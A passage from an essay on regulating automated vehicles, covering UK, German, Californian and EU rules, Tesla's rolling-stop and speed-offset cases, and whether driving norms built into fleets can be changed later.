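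Authorised vehicles must also be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. The government has to issue a Statement of Safety Principles that ensures this, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The department published a draft in *Automated vehicles* on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. Most of this is still a plan. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full set of rules to be in place by late 2027.

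*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists the draft's five themes of good driving, which include obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and interacting with other road users. The waiting car does well on the first of these three and arguably badly on the other two. A regulator could therefore ask whether a careful and competent driver would have stayed beyond a bend for two minutes, which is a better question than whether the car broke a rule.

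A regulator might never ask that question, though. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* lists traffic infractions among the triggers for withdrawing or suspending an authorisation, but the car committed none. Another trigger is that the vehicle no longer passes the test for driving itself safely and legally. But the principles will also guide how officials assess a whole fleet over time, and a fleet that crashes less often than good human drivers could pass that assessment even if its cars keep stopping beyond bends.

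### Germany's supervisor and its ban on weighing people

Germany's law on autonomous driving, which took effect in July 2021, covers almost exactly the case of the car behind the van. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop in as safe a place as possible and turn on its hazard lights. It then sends a suggested manoeuvre, with the data needed to judge the situation, to a "technical supervisor", a person who monitors the vehicle remotely. The supervisor decides whether to allow the manoeuvre.

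This gives part of the decision back to a person who knows about this particular van. The motorcyclist could ask the supervisor why the car was still there after two minutes, and get an answer based on what happened that morning. She would probably also have seen the hazard lights, though perhaps not before the bend. As with Waymo's remote staff, the supervisor's answer may be wrong or late.

Compensation is simpler. The registered keeper is liable for the harm the vehicle does whether or not anyone was at fault, as with ordinary cars in Germany, and insurance covers the cost.

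The same section regulates unavoidable accidents. The system must put human life above all other interests, and if it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. Such a ban makes sense for engineers, who could write down a preference months in advance, but makes little sense for a human driver, who swerves before she has thought about anyone's age. A clear advantage of deciding early is therefore that lawmakers can rule out a bad reason before anybody acts on it.

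Pesch thinks such dilemmas distract people from the real ethical issues, since only a psychopath would program a car to kill five people instead of one. He is probably right that they are rare. The German ban leaves most everyday choices open, including how long to wait. It would probably also permit the ranking that nuTonomy tested, which counts collisions as worse when the car would be at fault, because fault depends on what people do rather than who they are.

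### California's notices

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket, because a ticket for bad driving goes to the driver and the car had none. The state had passed a law the year before, partly because of earlier cases like this one. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV.

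A notice carries no fine, but it has force because the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit, which matters far more to a large operator than the price of a ticket. Notices also put the fault on record. Twenty of them about the same turn suggest that something is wrong with the software in every car, whereas a ticket punishes one driver for one turn. Like the British trigger, however, a notice depends on a violation. An officer who came upon the car behind the van could issue one only by arguing that the car was unlawfully blocking the road.

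### Whether liability brings back reasons

Pesch expects a solution to the disputes over liability after "some time and some conflict", but he doubts whether people will still have to justify how vehicles drive. The three legal systems suggest that he is partly right, because people have less to explain when the law makes compensation easier to get. If the German keeper pays regardless of fault, the motorcyclist's lawyer need not ask why the car waited. The common fund that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose would have the same effect. A negligence claim does raise the question, since the court must decide whether the company acted reasonably, but the company can settle before it has to answer.

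The most detailed reasons a company has given for its cars' behaviour are in Waymo's recall report on the stopped school buses. Nobody had been hurt and no victim needed compensation, but Waymo explained what had gone wrong because it had a duty to report a safety defect.

When the British government first asked for evidence, it said that explainability did not need to be a separate safety principle, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Act does let regulators demand information, and makes it a crime for companies to give them false information about safety. Officials may get explanations by using these powers, but the powers do not give the motorcyclist a right to one.

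Even a frank company may have only limited reasons to offer. If the car follows a written ranking, an engineer can say that the team feared head-on collisions and expected waits to be short. The motorcyclist can object that the team forgot about bends, and the engineer can agree. Pesch thinks automation will end this kind of exchange, but here it still takes place, although later and with someone who was not on the road. If the car uses a learned network, the engineer can explain why the company chose the training data and considered the test results good enough, but may be unable to say why the car waited.

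Liability therefore only partly restores the motorcyclist's ability to learn the reasons for a decision. It ensures there is a company to ask, and sometimes gives that company a motive to keep good records. To get an answer, she also needs someone who understood the choice when the company made it, a written record of the reasons, and a right to see that record. A legislature could require all three without changing who pays for her broken leg.

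## Whether built-in norms can be changed later

Besides an explanation, the motorcyclist may want the company to stop its cars from waiting beyond bends. Pesch doubts that people will be able to make such changes. He argues that a design choice limits later choices unless people replace the whole system at once, which he considers virtually impossible. This is called lock-in, when an early choice becomes too costly or entangled to reverse.

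Pesch's main example is air travel. Governments made flying attractive, partly by leaving kerosene untaxed, so that everybody could get to know other cultures. Everyone now knows that flying harms the environment, but the tax exemption is still hard to remove. Trains can't easily replace planes, partly because European countries built tracks of different widths. He expects the same problem with driving. Moral issues that nobody considers today may become urgent later, when "we can't go back".

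His two examples are hard to change for different reasons. A country that changes its track width has to rebuild its lines and trains, whereas taxing kerosene wouldn't require altering any aircraft. The obstacles to the tax are agreements between governments, and the airlines and passengers who now rely on cheap flights. A system that is locked in one respect can still be easy to change in another, as aviation is with safety. Stilgoe cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought aviation was better placed to pursue safety than any other high-risk system because of the way the industry learns.

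### Collingridge's dilemma and changing values

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. He advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could detect and correct cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

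Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft, adds that values can change as well as knowledge. A new value may become relevant to a technology, or people may rank familiar values differently. He suggests making designs adaptable, so that engineers can alter them later; flexible, so that people can use them differently without altering them; or robust, so that they remain acceptable when values change. A car that gives cyclists plenty of room is fairly robust in this respect, because people are unlikely to object whether they come to care more about safety or about pleasant cycling.

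The strongest reply to Pesch is that automated vehicles are unusually adaptable. Waymo installed its first school-bus correction in about 3,000 cars in less than two weeks. Teaching millions of human drivers to behave differently around school buses could take years of lessons and fines. If late changes are this easy, Collingridge's dilemma is a much less serious problem.

### Tesla's rolling stop

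Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. In October 2020, Tesla gave it a function called "rolling stop", which let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping first. Many human drivers do the same. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions:

- the driver had switched the function on;
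- the car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph;
- the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

This was more careful than the human habit. A defender could say that the car followed the purpose of the sign, since it rolled through only when there was nobody to give way to. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there were "no safety issues", and Tesla knew of no collisions. But the software could only take account of people it detected. A full stop gives a car more time to notice a child behind a hedge, and protects her even before the software detects her.

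Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, after the norm had been in use for 15 months, Tesla decided to disable the function in all 53,822 affected vehicles through an update starting in early February.

Tesla chose the rolling-stop norm, and each driver could accept or decline it. Most states had already outlawed rolling stops, according to Motor Authority. But NHTSA enforces federal law on safety defects, not state traffic law, so its letter *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022) identifies the problem as crash risk and does not mention illegality. The letter also includes a reminder that manufacturers may not sell a vehicle with a defect they have reported until they fix it.

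Formally, Tesla itself decided to disable rolling stops. Its filing calls the decision voluntary, and Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the recall as proactive. However, Tesla made the decision one day after a second meeting with NHTSA, which can order recalls, so it is reasonable to think that the agency's view mattered a great deal.

The case is good evidence against Pesch's claim that there is no going back. But it was an easy case, because the norm was a separate function that engineers could switch off. If the cars had learned the behaviour from recorded driving, engineers would have had to change the recordings or the rewards, retrain the network and check that nothing else had got worse. Switching off the function did not guarantee full stops, however. A year later, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles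 with FSD for faults that again included incomplete stops, as well as failures to follow speed limits, according to Fortune (2023). The old function had not necessarily returned, since other parts of the software could produce the same behaviour.

### Letting drivers choose an assertive style

In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driving style called "Mad Max". It has higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing "Hurry" style, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Some drivers wrote on social media that cars using it could exceed speed limits. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025).

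Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or entered opposing lanes. Because the driver is legally responsible, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) focuses on whether the software acts so unexpectedly that the driver cannot supervise it. In December, the agency demanded that Tesla describe every related software change, its reasons for the change and its assessment of the effect on safety. It also asked about changes planned for the next 120 days. Failing to answer could cost Tesla up to about $139 million in penalties. A regulator can use this power to find out why a company changed a norm, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) concerns traffic signals, signs and lane markings, and does not mention speed profiles.

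In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the European Union to approve Tesla's FSD. It used an exception for technologies that have no common EU rules yet, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. The European version replaced the named driving styles with a "speed offset", which let the driver set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. In a 30 km/h zone, the car could therefore drive at 45 km/h. Its braking distance would then be 2.25 times as long as at 30 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

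Sweden's transport administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the function. It argued that letting an automated system systematically exceed speed limits could weaken the legal framework and reduce the safety benefits of automation (周, 2026, *自动驾驶可以超速？*). In September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected on legal grounds in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). That month, a Belgian group also reported that FSD had exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones around Brussels where it tested the system, and had tried to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*).

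*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on 3 November RDW approved the 10 per cent cap on the speed offset that Tesla had requested. The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, and Tesla distributes the change by update. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Germany had said it would support EU-wide approval if Tesla renamed the system and accepted this cap. Tesla did both, and FSD in Europe is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving".

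The regulators had power over Tesla because it needed their votes. EU-wide approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. If the states refuse, the provisional Dutch approval lapses after six months, as do the national approvals that rely on it. The vote may take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). In the United States, carmakers do not need approval before they sell a vehicle, so NHTSA usually has to act after vehicles with a given norm are already on the road. The European procedure lets governments intervene earlier, when Collingridge thought change was easiest.

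A driver can still choose to do 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, so regulators have compromised by accepting a small amount of deliberate speeding, much as police often do with human drivers. Resetting the offset is probably as important as the cap, because the car now keeps to the limit unless the driver chooses to exceed it on that journey.

Letting the person inside choose a driving style makes a car flexible in van de Poel's sense, but pedestrians bear much of the risk when a driver selects a higher speed, and they cannot change the setting. The argument that the driver is responsible also weakens as cars need less supervision. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and lists three videos as evidence, so the claim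 still needs to be tested.

### What an update cannot change

The speed offset was a number, and Tesla could change it quickly once it had a reason to. Other changes take more work, and some require more than changing the software.

| What people may want to change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A number, such as the speed offset | An update |
| A written rule or its ranking | An update, after checking for conflicts with other rules |
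| A habit learned from recordings | New data or rewards, retraining and fresh tests |
| Road layouts | Construction |
| Legal standards | Legislation or agreement between governments |
| Other people's habits | Time, and reasons to change |
| Dependence on a few companies | Competitors or a public alternative |

Road layouts matter because companies may find it easier to change the road than the software. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on interviews with about 50 developers, academics and others involved with the technology. It describes one strategy of reducing the complexity of the space in which the vehicles drive. A city might do this by fencing off pavements or removing informal crossings. If residents later wanted to cross freely again, the company could update its cars overnight, but the city would still have to remove the fences.

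Drivers in Sweden switched from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in 1967. The preparations had taken about four years, because the country had to alter signs and junctions and replace or rebuild buses whose doors opened on the wrong side. Human habits that are conventions, such as which side to drive on, can therefore change quickly, while the physical surroundings may take longer.

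Dependence on a few companies could cause the most serious lock-in. When California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, people could still drive themselves. But if a city had closed most of its car parks and bus routes because residents used robotaxis, and few young adults had learned to drive, the same order would leave people unable to get to work. Officials would hesitate to give it, so the city would have lost much of its power to make the company change its software, even if the change took only a week.

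### One norm for a whole fleet

Driving customs usually change without anybody's permission. At the roundabout near Madrid, drivers let others in when their own exit was blocked. If some of them stopped doing so, others might honk, imitate them or keep to the custom, and it would gradually weaken or recover. A fleet that follows one policy everywhere doesn't adjust car by car. An interviewee told Tennant and Stilgoe that "no vehicle learns". The vehicle records data, and the learning happens at the company, in the software that supports the whole fleet. A honk may therefore have no effect on how the fleet drives unless someone at the company decides that it matters.

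A simple model shows how much influence a fleet could have. Suppose drivers let others merge only if they see at least 60 per cent of cars doing so. If automated cars make up a share *f* of traffic and always let others in, and a share *h* of human drivers do so, then the share that people see is

*f* + (1 − *f*)*h*

If half of human drivers let others in and no cars are automated, people see 50 per cent of cars letting others in, and the custom fades. If a quarter of the cars are automated and always let others in, people see 62.5 per cent, and the custom survives. Automated cars that never let anyone in have the opposite effect. If they make up a quarter of the cars and 70 per cent of human drivers let others in, people see only 52.5 per cent, and a healthy custom begins to fail.

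The model assumes that people treat an automated car as evidence of what other drivers do, but they may learn to recognise such cars and disregard how they drive. Bicchieri's account also requires people to believe that others expect them to conform, and it is unclear whether anyone would feel that a robotaxi expects something of them. No study seems to have measured how a large fleet affects a city's driving customs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

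Cars in a fleet might also end up copying one another. According to the Finnish regulator Traficom, Tesla's system may adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit. This is a sensible way to follow local practice while most other drivers are human. But if many of the surrounding cars run the same software, they base their speed partly on one another's, and an engineer who later studies the recordings could mistake the result for a local custom.

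However, local bargaining can leave out people it affects. When drivers let one another turn left at a green light, the pedestrians in the side street have no say. A fleet that reliably stops for pedestrians could help them without waiting for thousands of drivers to change their minds. It could also restore a norm that most people would like to follow but have given up on because they doubt that others will. These advantages of uniformity depend on who chooses the norm and whether the people affected can object.

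Companies can apply different norms in different places. Tesla offers different speed settings in Europe and the United States, and it can also adjust how its cars drive at a single location. After several cars using FSD ran red lights at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, NHTSA examined the problem with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, and Tesla took action to fix it at that intersection. Running a red light is an obvious violation, and these agencies exist to deal with such violations. Residents who wanted automated cars to take turns differently at their local roundabout would have a harder time finding anyone with the authority to make the company respond.
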